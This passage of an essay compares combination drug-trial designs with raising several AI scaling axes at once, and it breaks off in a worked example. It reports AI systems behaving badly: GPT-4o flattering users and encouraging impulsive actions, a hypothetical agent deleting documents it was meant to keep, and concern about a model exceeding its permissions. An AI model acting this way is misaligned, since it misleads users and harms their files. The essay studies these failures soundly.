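# Drug-combination dose-finding designs as a model for raising several AI scaling axes at once

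## The problem of raising several doses, or several AI axes, at once

A drug-combination dose-finding design is a plan for an early clinical trial in which patients take two or more drugs together to find out how much of each they can tolerate. It sets the starting combination, the number of patients at each step, and a rule for whether the next patients get more or less. Most of this work comes from cancer medicine, where doctors increasingly treat patients with several drugs at once and cannot tell in advance which combinations are more dangerous.

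AI developers have a similar problem. A new system may differ from the last one in the size of the underlying model, its later training, the software around it and what it may do without asking. Any of these changes can make the system more useful, more dangerous or both. A developer who raises several of these axes at once wants to know how far they can go up together, and in what order.

### Finding the dose of one drug

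Phase 1 is the first stage of testing in people. According to the trade publication Clinical Leader (2026), trials usually examine safety in small groups in phase 1, efficacy and side effects in hundreds of people in phase 2, and benefit over the standard treatment on a larger scale in phase 3.

For cancer drugs, the first stage is also a search for a dose. Before it starts, the investigators write down the dose-limiting toxicities, which are the side effects serious enough to count against going higher. They also choose a target rate, the share of patients with such a toxicity that they will accept. The target is above zero because a more toxic dose may also offer patients a better chance of successful treatment, as *A Comparison of Model-Free Phase I Dose Escalation Designs* (Barnett, George and colleagues, 2021) explains. The maximum tolerated dose is the dose whose toxicity rate is closest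 to the target.

Ananthakrishnan, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *An overview of the BOIN design and its current extensions*, set out one procedure for finding it, the Bayesian Optimal Interval design, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recognised in 2021 as fit for this purpose. Write φ for the target rate, φ₁ for a rate so low that the dose is probably too weak to help, and φ₂ for a rate that is plainly too high. The recommended defaults are φ₁ = 0.6φ and φ₂ = 1.4φ. Two cut-offs follow:

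λ₁ = log[(1 − φ₁)/(1 − φ)] / log[φ(1 − φ₁)/(φ₁(1 − φ))]

λ₂ = log[(1 − φ)/(1 − φ₂)] / log[φ₂(1 − φ)/(φ(1 − φ₂))]

These values minimize the chance of a wrong step up or down. For a target of 30%, they are about 23.6% and 35.9%.

Suppose the investigators treat patients in cohorts of three, starting at the lowest dose. If none of the first three has a dose-limiting toxicity, the observed rate of zero is below the lower cut-off, and the next cohort gets a higher dose, one level up. If one of the three has a toxicity, the rate of 0.33 falls between the cut-offs, and the next cohort gets the same dose. If none of those three patients has a toxicity, the rate drops to one in six and the trial moves up a level. If two of the three patients in a cohort have toxicities, the next cohort goes down a level. If all three do, the probability that the true rate exceeds 30%, starting from no prior information,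 is over 99%. That is above the 95% limit in the rules, so the investigators abandon that dose and every higher one for the rest of the trial. When they reach the planned number of patients, they smooth the observed rates so that none falls as the dose rises, and pick the dose whose smoothed rate is nearest the target.

All of this assumes that more drug means more toxicity. *trialr* (2019), a paper on software for such trials, cites the adage that the dose makes the poison. The assumption lets investigators rule out doses that nobody has taken. If three out of three patients have toxicities at the fourth dose, investigators can rule out the fifth as well, whereas without the assumption those results would have no bearing on it. A second assumption, that more drug also does more good, is less reliable. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues note that in many newer immunotherapy drugs, toxicity keeps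 rising with the dose while the benefit may level off early, so that the best dose is lower than the highest tolerable one.

### Why a second drug breaks the scheme

Assuming that toxicity rises with dose is enough to rank the doses of one drug. Doses of two drugs form a grid, and the same assumption is enough to rank only some of the combinations that investigators need to compare.

Barnett and colleagues use a trial of two cancer drugs, neratinib and temsirolimus, as a case study. If each drug had three doses, there would be nine combinations. Compared with the middle combination, any combination with more of one drug and no less of the other is at least as toxic, and any with less of one and no more of the other is at most as toxic. The remaining two combinations pair a high dose of one drug with a low dose of the other, and nobody knows whether raising one dose while lowering the other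 increases or reduces overall toxicity. Three toxicities in three patients on the middle combination would therefore rule out the three combinations above it, but either of the remaining two might be quite safe, or more toxic than the middle one.

Testing all nine combinations in cohorts of three is not a good solution, because it would take 27 patients and give many of them mixtures that are obviously too weak or too strong. Earlier trials of each drug alone help, and some designs use their results as a starting estimate, but two drugs can interact, often to the patient's benefit and often with extra toxicity. The investigators want to find a maximum tolerated combination, one whose chance of dose-limiting toxicity is closest to the target, and there may be several on the same grid.

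Statisticians have produced many designs for this setting, but clinicians have been slow to adopt them. Barnett and colleagues cite a survey in which fewer than 5% of cancer combination trials between 2011 and 2013 used anything other than simple fixed rules, even though several studies had shown that such rules perform badly with two drugs. A design that is sound in theory may therefore have been little used in practice, which matters when borrowing it for another field.

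### Four axes of an AI system

*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) divides the life of an AI system into pretraining, post-training and deployment. Splitting deployment into the software around the model and the freedom the system has gives four axes. A developer can set a level on each, much as a doctor sets the dose of each drug.

Scale is the computing power, data and model size that go into pretraining, the first, general stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Ord cites an estimate that the computing power for this stage grew about fivefold a year between 2020 and 2024. For some years, lawmakers treated this axis as a stand-in for all the others. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, explains that they did so because researchers had found that a model's error falls predictably as data and computing power rise, so regulators could use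 those inputs alone to guess roughly what was coming. The EU's AI Act accordingly presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Such a rule treats AI as a single drug with training compute as its dose. Caputo objected that capabilities had begun to come from other sources, and that the Act's word "model" fits badly where the risk lies in a whole system or agent.

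Post-training follows pretraining and shapes a model's skills and conduct through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (rewarding the model for good answers). xAI reportedly used about as much computing power on reinforcement learning as on pretraining for its model Grok 4.

Scaffolding, which some sources call the harness, is the software around the model: prompts, tools, memory, the loop that lets it act step by step, and the setting for how long it reasons before it answers. The reasoning setting can greatly affect performance. Ord cites work suggesting that using ten times more computing power while the model works on a task can improve performance as much as using three to ten times more in pretraining, though the gains often level off after a few tenfold increases. As with the immunotherapy drugs, increasing the amount does not always improve results, even leaving the danger aside.

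Permissions cover what the system may do without asking and which accounts, files and networks it can reach. An assistant that can read a company's files has a lower level of permissions than one that can also edit them or send them to outsiders. However, a system may exceed the limits set for it. According to IT之家's *AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI shelved its newest model after tests, partly out of concern over whether it stayed within its permissions. Doctors face the same difficulty when a patient takes a different dose from the one prescribed.

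These axes are harder to separate than two drugs. Ord mentions reports that OpenAI trained its o3 model on material from many runs of an earlier reasoning model, o1. If so, long reasoning, which was a scaffolding setting in o1, became part of post-training in o3.

The axes differ most in how quickly a developer can undo an increase. Scaffolding and permissions are software settings that an engineer can restore within minutes. Scale and post-training are built into the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so changing either takes another training run of weeks or months. This is an inference from what each change involves, not from measured rollback times. It is consistent with *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), which observes that the largest models have long development cycles because they need heavy computing and are expensive to train.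 It also fits the distinction in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) between evaluating a base model and evaluating the product that a company later builds on it.

A developer who has kept a checkpoint, a saved copy of the earlier model, can quickly restore it, but this undoes everything that changed in training since then, wanted or not. Removing one ingredient while keeping the rest requires training again. A developer can also reverse a change in permissions but may not be able to reverse its consequences, since withdrawing an agent's access to email does not recall the messages it has sent.

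Ranking combinations by risk is also much harder with four AI axes than with two drugs. With three levels on each axis, there are 81 combinations. Even if a step up on any axis never lowers the risk, a developer could conclude only that 15 combinations are at least as risky as the middle one and 15 are at most as risky. The other 50 could not be ranked against it. On the two-drug grid, only 2 of the 8 other combinations could not be ranked against the middle one.

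### What earlier comparisons with drug trials cover

Several writers have compared AI development with drug testing, and most of them borrow either the idea of official approval or the idea of phases. Shibu (2026) reports in *He Helped Create Modern AI* that the AI pioneer and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton called in October 2026 for an approval process modeled on the FDA's. Companies would have to convince a regulator that a system is safe before releasing it. According to IT之家, Hinton said that drug makers spend about a billion dollars on this and that AI should face at least as much. *Certified Safe* (2024) had already described how such approval might work for the most advanced models, with clinical trials and aircraft certification among its precedents.

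For medical AI, Hernandez-Boussard, Landman and colleagues (2025) propose four phases modeled on those used for drugs: safety, efficacy, effectiveness against an existing standard, and monitoring. In *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) draw two lessons from medicine: test in stages before release, and require harms to be reported afterward. As an example of such reporting, they cite heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, which was detected through a reporting database and led to adjusted dosage advice for boys and young men.

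The fullest comparison is an undated essay by a physician with experience of clinical trials, *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*. It compares the steps of drug development with those of AI development and finds that they match fairly well until the trials in patients begin. From there, AI development has no controlled testing in real conditions, only public betas and gradual rollouts. The essay also contrasts drug companies, which need new studies to show that the old evidence still applies when they modify a drug, with AI developers, which typically just deploy the update. However, it treats the modified product as one thing and does not cover what happens when several parts of it change together.

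The closest thing to dose escalation in this literature is a 2023 suggestion by Greg Brockman of OpenAI, reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's blog. Brockman proposed releasing successive checkpoints of the same training run, so that the public would get a series of slightly better systems instead of rare large jumps. This would raise the dose along only one axis.

A limited search found no work that applies dose-escalation designs to the scaling of AI, which is weak evidence that none exists. The closest match, *TrialDesignBench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), instead applies AI to trial design, testing how well language models choose designs for 617 early cancer trials. The comparison between drugs in a combination and axes of an AI system therefore has no established literature to support it, and has to be judged on the reasons given for it.

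### Whether it is tolerable, and what caused it

One of those reasons concerns the purpose of combination designs. A developer whose new system misbehaves needs to know whether this combination of levels is tolerable (the safety question) and which of the changes produced the new behaviour (the attribution question).

Statisticians built combination designs to assess safety. In the designs that Barnett and colleagues compare, investigators record how many patients received each combination and how many of them had a toxic response, but not which drug was responsible. The trial does not need that information, because it is meant to choose a combination to take into phase II. The surface-free design does include a separate term for each step up in each drug, but it assumes that a given step multiplies the patient's chance of avoiding toxicity by the same factor whatever the dose of the other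 drug. Its separation of the two drugs' effects therefore depends on that assumption at least as much as on the data.

AI developers have more reason than drug researchers to find out which change caused a problem, because they often reuse the parts of a system separately, whereas two drugs in a combination trial are usually meant to be given together. Suppose a company gives its office agent a new model, a longer working loop and the right to edit files, all in one update, and the agent starts deleting documents it was supposed to keep. The company can quickly conclude that this combination is not tolerable and go back to the old one. But it will also want to use the new model in its customer-service product and its coding tool. If the editing rights caused the fault, those products may be fine. If the model's post-training caused it, the fault may appear in them too.

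Attribution is hard even with good will and full records. Weidinger and colleagues observe that a generative system can produce different outputs from the same input, which makes it difficult to trace what the system does back to choices about training data, model design or the user interface. OpenAI has faced the question of attribution with GPT-4o, and Anthropic with its coding agent, Claude Code. Finding the cause also doesn't settle whether the system is safe. The company in the example might establish beyond doubt that the longer loop caused the deletions, shorten the loop, and still not know whether the new model with editing rights is a tolerable combination.

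## What it means to say that one change caused a behaviour

Three things in the office agent changed at once before it began deleting documents. The question of cause is already hard with two. Suppose that the company left the agent's permissions alone and changed only the model's post-training and the scaffolding around it. Suppose also that engineers then ran every mix of old and new many times, and counted how often the agent deleted a document it should have kept. These figures are invented:

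| | Old scaffolding | New scaffolding |
|---|---|---|
| **Old post-training** | 1% | 2% |
| **New post-training** | 2% | 20% |

The separate effect of a change is the difference it makes when nothing else changes. Here it is one percentage point for the post-training and one for the scaffolding. If the two effects simply added up, the agent with both changes would delete documents in 3% of runs. It does so in 20%, and the remaining 17 points are the interaction. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* gives the general formula for two treatments:

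interaction = p₁₁ − p₁₀ − p₀₁ + p₀₀

Here p₁₁ is the rate with both treatments, p₁₀ and p₀₁ are the rates with only one of them, and p₀₀ is the rate with neither.

The same paper also defines interaction as a ratio, (p₁₁ × p₀₀) / (p₁₀ × p₀₁), which equals 1 when there is no interaction and 5 for the agent. The choice of scale makes little difference when the interaction is this large, but it can reverse the conclusion about a small one. If the rate with both changes had been 3.5%, it would have been above the 3% predicted by adding the two effects and below the 4% predicted by doubling the rate twice. One analyst could then report that the changes made each other worse, and another that they partly cancelled out. The first formula is more useful to a developer who counts harmful runs, because it translates directly into a number of extra deletions.

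Most developers never see the whole table. If the company released both changes together, it would know only the 1% and the 20%. Those two numbers are consistent with the table, but also with the new post-training accounting for all 19 points, or the scaffolding accounting for all of them. Because the company made the two changes together, they are confounded, and no analysis of the two numbers can separate their effects. More runs of the old and new versions would measure the 19-point increase more precisely but wouldn't show how much each change contributed.

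An engineer might try to separate the effects of several changes afterwards by starting from the old version and swapping in one change at a time. Mei and Lin (2026), in *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes*, describe how bank analysts use this procedure to explain why one forecast of credit losses differs from the last. The analyst replaces one input, reruns the system, attributes the difference to that input, and goes on to the next. The attributed amounts always add up to the total change, but each one depends on the order in which the inputs are replaced.

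If the engineer swaps in the new post-training first, the rate rises from 1% to 2%, so the post-training is assigned 1 percentage point. Swapping in the scaffolding then raises the rate from 2% to 20%, so the scaffolding is assigned 18 points. In the opposite order, the scaffolding is assigned 1 point and the post-training 18, although the final agent is the same. In a company, the order often depends only on which team finished first, so the team that ships second is blamed for 18 points of an increase that required both changes.

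The usual solution is to average each change's contribution over all the orders, which gives each change (1 + 18) / 2 = 9.5 points. This average is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in a 1953 paper on cooperative games. *Why did the distribution change?* (2021) lists four conditions that only the Shapley value meets together. The shares add up to the total, changes that always contribute the same amount get equal shares, a change that never contributes anything gets nothing, and when two outcomes are added together, each change's share of the sum equals the sum of its shares of the two outcomes.

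This approach requires building and testing every mixture of the changes. With k changes there are 2ᵏ versions, two of which (the old system and the new one) usually exist already. One change on each of the four AI axes would mean 14 more versions, and ten small changes would mean 1,022. Mei and Lin add that every mixture has to run and make sense, and suggest treating inputs that depend on each other as one. Some changes to AI systems also depend on each other. If the new scaffolding relies on a tool format that only the new post-training teaches, testing the old model in the new scaffolding measures little except that mismatch.

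### Removal, credit and mechanism

A split of 9.5 points each is fair, but someone who asks what caused the deletions probably wants to know what to remove to make them stop. *Educational note* quotes an early definition from epidemiology that fits this question, Abraham Lilienfeld's of 1957, under which a factor causes a disease if less exposure to the factor means less of the disease. Both of the agent's changes qualify, because withdrawing either one lowers the rate by 18 points, from 20% to 2%.

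The two causes account for 18 points each, which adds up to 36 although the rise was only 19. The total can exceed the rise because the same points can depend on both changes. *The causal pie model* paraphrases an illustration by the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman, in which the lights in a house need a bulb, wiring, a switch that is on, a power grid and a power source. If any of the five is missing, the lights go out, so each is 100% responsible and together they make 500%. In this sense, the deletions have no single cause, and the company doesn't need one. It can withdraw whichever change is easier to withdraw, which here is the scaffolding. That choice is not evidence that the scaffolding is at fault.

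Removing one change at a time gives the wrong answer when either change is enough on its own to cause the behaviour. *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value* (2021) includes an investing example in which whichever feature enters first gets all the credit and the second gets none. The equivalent for the agent would be a 20% rate with the new post-training alone, 20% with the new scaffolding alone, and 20% with both. An engineer who removed each change in turn, restoring the first before removing the second, would see no improvement either time and wrongly clear both.

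In this second case, the Shapley value of each change is again 9.5 points. The shares are therefore the same whether the company can almost repair the agent by withdrawing either change or can repair it only by withdrawing both, so they are a poor guide to repairs. They do suit the banks' purpose of explaining to risk managers how a total breaks down.

The remaining sense of "cause" is the mechanism, meaning how the changes produced the behaviour. *Unraveling Causality* separates "what if?" from "why does it happen?", and the table of four rates answers only the first question. The new post-training may have rewarded the model for leaving a tidy folder, while the new scaffolding gave it a longer loop and so enough time to start tidying. Or the new scaffolding may have shortened the agent's memory and dropped the instruction to keep certain files, while the new post-training made the model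 less likely to ask. Either mechanism could produce the same four rates. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a set of guidelines for medical research, makes the same point about disease, where an interaction on either scale does not point to a particular biological mechanism.

The mechanism matters because the company wants to use the new model elsewhere. The danger is in products with long loops if the first explanation is true, and in products that shorten the agent's memory if the second is.

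*Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how OpenAI found the mechanism behind one behaviour. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" appeared in ChatGPT's answers 175% more often. The optional "Nerdy" style setting produced 2.5% of all answers but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin". Engineers then compared answers to the same training tasks with and without creature words, and found that the reward signal built for the Nerdy style favoured the answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets they audited. The habit also spread to answers without the Nerdy setting, and later training could reinforce it because OpenAI reused some of the model's own answers as training material.

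OpenAI retired the setting in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking, the model then in use, mentioned goblins less often. The next model, GPT-5.5, never had the setting but used the words more than GPT-5.4 had, because the mechanism was in post-training and GPT-5.5's training had begun before the engineers found the source.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation). On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about a day.

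OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* first attributed the model's flattery to giving too much weight to short-term feedback from users. A few days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a more complicated explanation. Engineers usually test many small adjustments to post-training independently, combine them into one model, and evaluate that model for launch. This time the adjustments included changes to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have helped tip the model towards flattery once they were combined.

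During reinforcement learning, several reward signals score each answer. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen without any single change looking bad. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 5 points above a flattering one, and each of three new signals scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. The frank answer still leads by 3 points with one new signal and by 1 point with two. With all three, the flattering answer leads by 1 point, and training starts to push the model towards flattery. Testing the new signals singly or in pairs would therefore reveal no problem. Removing any one of the three would fix the model, so each counts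 as the cause if a cause is a change whose removal stops the behaviour. If credit is instead divided among the three, each gets a third.

OpenAI evaluated the combined model before launch. Its standard tests generally looked good, and in A/B tests, which compare versions on a small number of real users, people seemed to like the new one. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk for some time. Managers launched the model because of the good test results, despite the testers' unease. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

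*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees and differs somewhat from OpenAI's own account. OpenAI said its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but the article reports that the team in charge of ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel specifically to discuss the new version's sycophancy. The two accounts also differ on the cause. According to the article, teams examined the ingredients of the update and found a single cause, which was that training had put too much weight on the exchanges that users liked.

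The public evidence does not establish that the incident came from changes that were harmless separately but harmful together. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, so that the changes "looked beneficial individually" is little evidence of how sycophantic each one made the model. The user-feedback signal alone may have caused most of the harm. Sycophancy rates for versions with only some of the changes would settle the question, but OpenAI published none.

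The rollback also can't show how much of the problem was older than the April changes, because it compared a very sycophantic model with a less sycophantic one. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the last couple of updates as too sycophantic, and that these included the March version the company had just returned to. OpenAI did not want to go further back and lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

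Most of these changes also belong to the same axis, post-training, except memory, which is part of the scaffolding. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. The incident is therefore weak evidence about interactions between axes. It is better evidence that a developer can test the right combination and still release it because its tests lack the right measurement.

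### Claude Code, March and April 2026

Anthropic's case is better documented, and the fault was less dramatic. From early March 2026, users of its coding agent, Claude Code, complained that it had become forgetful and careless. On April 23 the company published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traced the complaints to three changes, all in the scaffolding.

| Change | Released | Reversed or fixed | Models affected |
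|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 | April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Old reasoning cleared after an idle hour, with a bug | March 26 | April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| System prompt limits on the length of answers | April 16 | April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic made the first change to cut long waits that made the program appear frozen. In its tests, the model had been slightly less intelligent at medium effort but had answered much faster. Users could switch back, but most kept the default.

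The second change was meant to delete the model's earlier reasoning once, when someone returned to a session after an hour away, to save money and time. Because of a bug, the program also deleted it on every later turn. The agent kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and the repeated deletions probably also used up people's usage allowances faster.

The third told the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality.

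Only the first two changes overlapped, from March 26 to April 7. The third arrived on the same day as a new model, Opus 4.7, so a user who switched to that model and got worse code on April 17 had both a new model and a new prompt. Each change also affected a different share of users. Together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline, which Anthropic at first found hard to tell from ordinary variation in complaints. The year before, in August and September 2025, it had also at first mistaken three separate infrastructure bugs for normal variation, according to InfoQ (2025).

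Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to find. One was an internal test of message queuing. The other changed how the program displayed the model's reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested builds meant for the public. They took over a week to confirm the cause. This is an interaction with its sign reversed, in which a change does harm alone but hardly any in the presence of another. An engineer who removed the faulty code from a session where the bug was suppressed would have seen no improvement and could have wrongly concluded that the code wasn't the cause.

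Anthropic found the effect of the prompt change by ablation, removing lines from the system prompt one at a time and testing the result on a broader set of evaluations than before. On one evaluation, one instruction accounted for a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew it. The instruction caused the drop in the sense that removing it changed the score, but its effect may depend on the rest of the prompt. Anthropic wrote that it hurt quality "in combination with other prompt changes", so the same line might have done less harm, or more, in a different prompt. The 3% is one line's effect on one evaluation and does not measure the decline that users saw.

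Meanwhile, users had been looking for the cause. The GitHub user benvanik (2026), in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, posted an analysis that Claude had written from the logs of 6,852 sessions. It attributed the decline in quality to a change that hid the model's reasoning from users. That change reached more than half of the reasoning blocks on March 8, the same day that someone independently reported worse quality. The agent also went from reading 6.6 files per edit to reading 2.0.

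The dates fit, but so do the dates of several other changes. By the same analysis, the estimated length of the model's reasoning had already fallen by about 67% in late February, before the hiding began. At about the same time, the user had also gone from running one to three sessions at once to running ten or more, which could account for some of the trouble. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting on Hacker News as bcherny, replied that hiding the reasoning changed only the display, not how the model thought. He gave two more likely reasons for the shorter reasoning, the lower default effort and a February 9 switch that let the model decide how long to think.

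Anthropic's later account lists three changes, and that February switch is not one of them. The omission may be justified, since Cherny said the new mode tends to work better than a fixed budget. But one user's logs show a decline that started before any of the three changes, and the account doesn't explain it.

Others doubted the explanation for different reasons. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reported that the company's early statements had implied nothing was wrong and that some customers suspected a shortage of computing power. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* mentions users who objected that Claude Code often hands work to a smaller model without making this obvious, a practice the company's account leaves out.

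None of this shows that Anthropic's diagnosis is wrong, and it is far more specific than most, with dates, versions and fixes for all three faults. But the company chose which changes to examine and which results to publish. It gave no figures for sessions that had both lower effort and the memory bug, so readers can't tell whether the two made each other worse. They may well have, because an agent that thinks less at each step needs its earlier reasoning more.

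### Whether separate checks are enough

Checking each change separately and releasing those that pass can miss a harmful interaction between them. Suppose the company with the office agent accepts deletions in up to 5% of runs. Deletions occur in 2% of runs with only the new post-training, 2% with only the new scaffolding, and 20% with both. Separate checks would be enough if the company knew that the interaction added no more than 2 points, the gap between the predicted 3% and the limit, but those checks give no information about the size of the interaction.

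Tests of the separate changes can also easily miss a rare behaviour. If the true rate of deletions is 2%, a check of 20 runs would show none about two times in three. The same number of runs of the combined version would show at least one deletion almost 99% of the time. One test of the combination is therefore a better way to judge whether the release is tolerable than any number of tests of its parts, and it takes fewer runs.

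A test has to cover the combination that people will actually use. Anthropic's staff often worked with different builds from the public one, and the memory bug appeared only in sessions idle for more than an hour. The test also has to measure the right thing, and OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o did not. In response, OpenAI added sycophancy tests and decided that behaviour problems could block a launch. Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the public build and that it would run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every system prompt change.

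Checking each change separately is still worthwhile because it catches faults that a change has by itself and helps explain a failure of the combination. With two changes, the old version, the two single changes and the combination fill all four cells of the table, so the company can calculate each separate effect and the interaction. With three changes there are eight versions, and testing only the old one, the three single changes and the full combination leaves out the three pairs. Without the pairs, the company can tell that the changes interact but not whether two of them are enough to cause the behaviour.

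## Which combinations can be ranked by risk in advance

A developer who tests whole combinations has to choose which one to test next, and saves a lot of work if each result also applies to untested combinations. How many untested combinations a result applies to depends on which ones the developer can rank by risk before testing.

### Pairs on a three-by-three grid

One combination is at most as toxic as another if its dose of each drug is no higher. *PKComb-BOIN12* (2026), a design for cancer trials of two drugs, writes this as (j′, k′) ≤ (j, k) if and only if j′ ≤ j and k′ ≤ k, where j and k number the dose levels of the two drugs. This rule gives a partial order, which ranks some pairs of combinations and leaves others unranked.

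With three doses of each drug there are nine combinations and 36 pairs. The rule ranks 27 of them. In each of the other nine pairs, one combination has more of drug A and the other has more of drug B. For each combination, this table gives the number of others that investigators cannot rank against it:

| | Low A | Medium A | High A |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High B** | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| **Medium B** | 2 | 2 | 2 |
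| **Low B** | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The two corners with a 4 are the least informative places to run a test. If high A with low B is too toxic, the safety rule in *PKComb-BOIN12* drops that combination and every one above it, which here means only the two that add more B. The result gives no information about the four combinations with less A and more B.

The partial order also limits where each combination can stand in a full ranking from least to most toxic. *A benchmark for dose-finding studies with unknown ordering* (Mozgunov, Paoletti and Jaki, 2021) works out these limits for the same grid. Second place must go to either medium A with low B or low A with medium B. The middle combination can take any place from fourth to sixth, and low A with high B can take any place from third to seventh. A trial should therefore find its target more easily near the low-dose end of the grid, where few rankings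 are possible, than in the middle or at a corner that combines a high dose of one drug with a low dose of the other.

### Counting the complete orderings

A complete ordering ranks all the combinations without breaking the partial order. Two drugs at three dose levels each give nine combinations, which could be ranked in 362,880 ways, but only 42 of those rankings remain if more of a drug is never safer. *Design specification of Partial Ordering Continual Reassessment Method based on consistency conditions* (Chen and Mozgunov, 2024) gives 5 complete orderings for a two-by-three grid of dose levels, 462 for three by four, and 24,024 for four by four.

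Three drugs, A, B and C, at two levels each have 48 orderings, few enough to count by hand. *Counterexamples to conjectures about Subset Takeaway and counting linear extensions* (2017) states the general method, which is to pick a combination that could come last, remove it, and repeat. With three drugs, the combination with nothing raised must come first and the one with everything raised must come last. That leaves three combinations with one drug raised and three with two. The last of these six must have two drugs raised, which gives three choices. If it is B with C, the last of the remaining five must be A with B or A with C, which gives two choices. If that is A with B, four combinations are left. A alone and C alone must both come before A with C, in either order, and B alone can go in any of four places, which gives eight possibilities. The total is 3 × 2 × 8 = 48.

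The four AI axes at two levels each make 16 combinations. The same paper gives the number of complete orderings as 1,680,384, as does Madore's *Number of total orders extending inclusion on P({1,...,n})*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of number sequences. A shorter calculation confirms this by splitting each ordering into its safest eight combinations and its riskiest eight. Only 24 sets of eight can be the safest, and they come in four kinds. In three of these kinds, the set contains the combination with no axis raised, the four with one axis raised, and three of the six with two raised.

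| The rest of the safest eight | Sets of this kind | Ways to order each set | Orderings in total | Candidates for ninth place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three pairs among three of the axes | 4 | 336 | 451,584 | 4 |
| Three pairs that share one axis | 4 | 288 | 331,776 | 3 |
| Three pairs in a chain, such as AB, BC and CD | 12 | 272 | 887,808 | 3 |
| No such split: every combination that leaves one axis low | 4 | 48 | 9,216 | 1 |

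The 336 is the 48 orders just derived for three drugs multiplied by the seven places where the fourth axis, raised alone, could go. Reversing an ordering and swapping high and low on every axis turns its riskiest eight combinations into a safest eight of the same kind. The riskiest eight therefore have as many possible orders as the safest eight, so each possible safest eight contributes the square of its number in the third column. The four totals add up to 1,680,384 orderings. A fifth axis at two levels would raise the count to about 15 quintillion.

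Actual trial plans reach such numbers too. *Applying the Partial Order Continual Reassessment Method to High‐Dimensional Treatment Combinations* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from two of them. A proposal at the Stanford Cancer Institute for three drugs in childhood cancer allowed only 12 of the 24 possible combinations, and those 12 have 148 orderings. The other plan combined two doses of one drug with four doses of another and four schedules, giving 32 regimens and over a billion orderings. A billion is a loose lower limit. About 577 million orderings (24,024 × 24,024) put all 16 regimens with the lower dose of the first drug ahead of all 16 with the higher dose, and these are a small part of the total.

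For three drugs, two with two levels and one with three, Chen and colleagues give 2,163 orderings in their text but 2,452 in a table. Splitting each ordering in half, as above, also gives 2,452.

### How the partial-order continual reassessment method works

Nolan Wages and colleagues proposed the partial-order continual reassessment method (POCRM) in 2011, extending the single-drug continual reassessment method of 1990. The older method fits a curve of toxicity against dose, refits it after every cohort, and assigns the next cohort the dose whose estimated toxicity rate is closest to the target. POCRM does the same for several possible orderings of the combinations by toxicity at once.

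Before the trial, the investigators list a few possible orderings of the combinations by toxicity and guess a toxicity rate for each rank. Each ordering assigns these guesses to the combinations differently. After each cohort, the investigators fit one curve per ordering and calculate how well each ordering accounts for the results so far. They then use the curve from the most probable ordering to choose the next combination.

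The curve has a single parameter, a, and the estimated rate for a combination is its guess raised to the power a. If a = 1, the estimates equal the guesses. A larger a lowers every estimate and a smaller a raises every estimate, so a toxicity on one combination changes the estimates for all the others.

Mozgunov, Jaki and colleagues (2022) explained the idea to clinicians in *Practical implementation of the partial ordering continual reassessment method*, using an example with two drugs at two doses each and guessed risks of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. The two low doses together must rank as the least risky combination and the two high doses together as the riskiest. Ordering 1 puts high A with low B second and low A with high B third, and ordering 2 swaps them. Suppose the target risk is 20%, both orderings start out equally likely, and nine patients have taken part, with the invented results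 below.

| Combination | Toxicities | Guess, ordering 1 | Estimate, ordering 1 | Guess, ordering 2 | Estimate, ordering 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low A, low B | 0 of 3 | 10% | 9.6% | 10% | 12.1% |
| High A, low B | 0 of 3 | 20% | 19.5% | 30% | 33.2% |
| Low A, high B | 2 of 3 | 30% | 29.4% | 20% | 22.9% |
| High A, high B | not tried | 40% | 39.4% | 40% | 43.2% |

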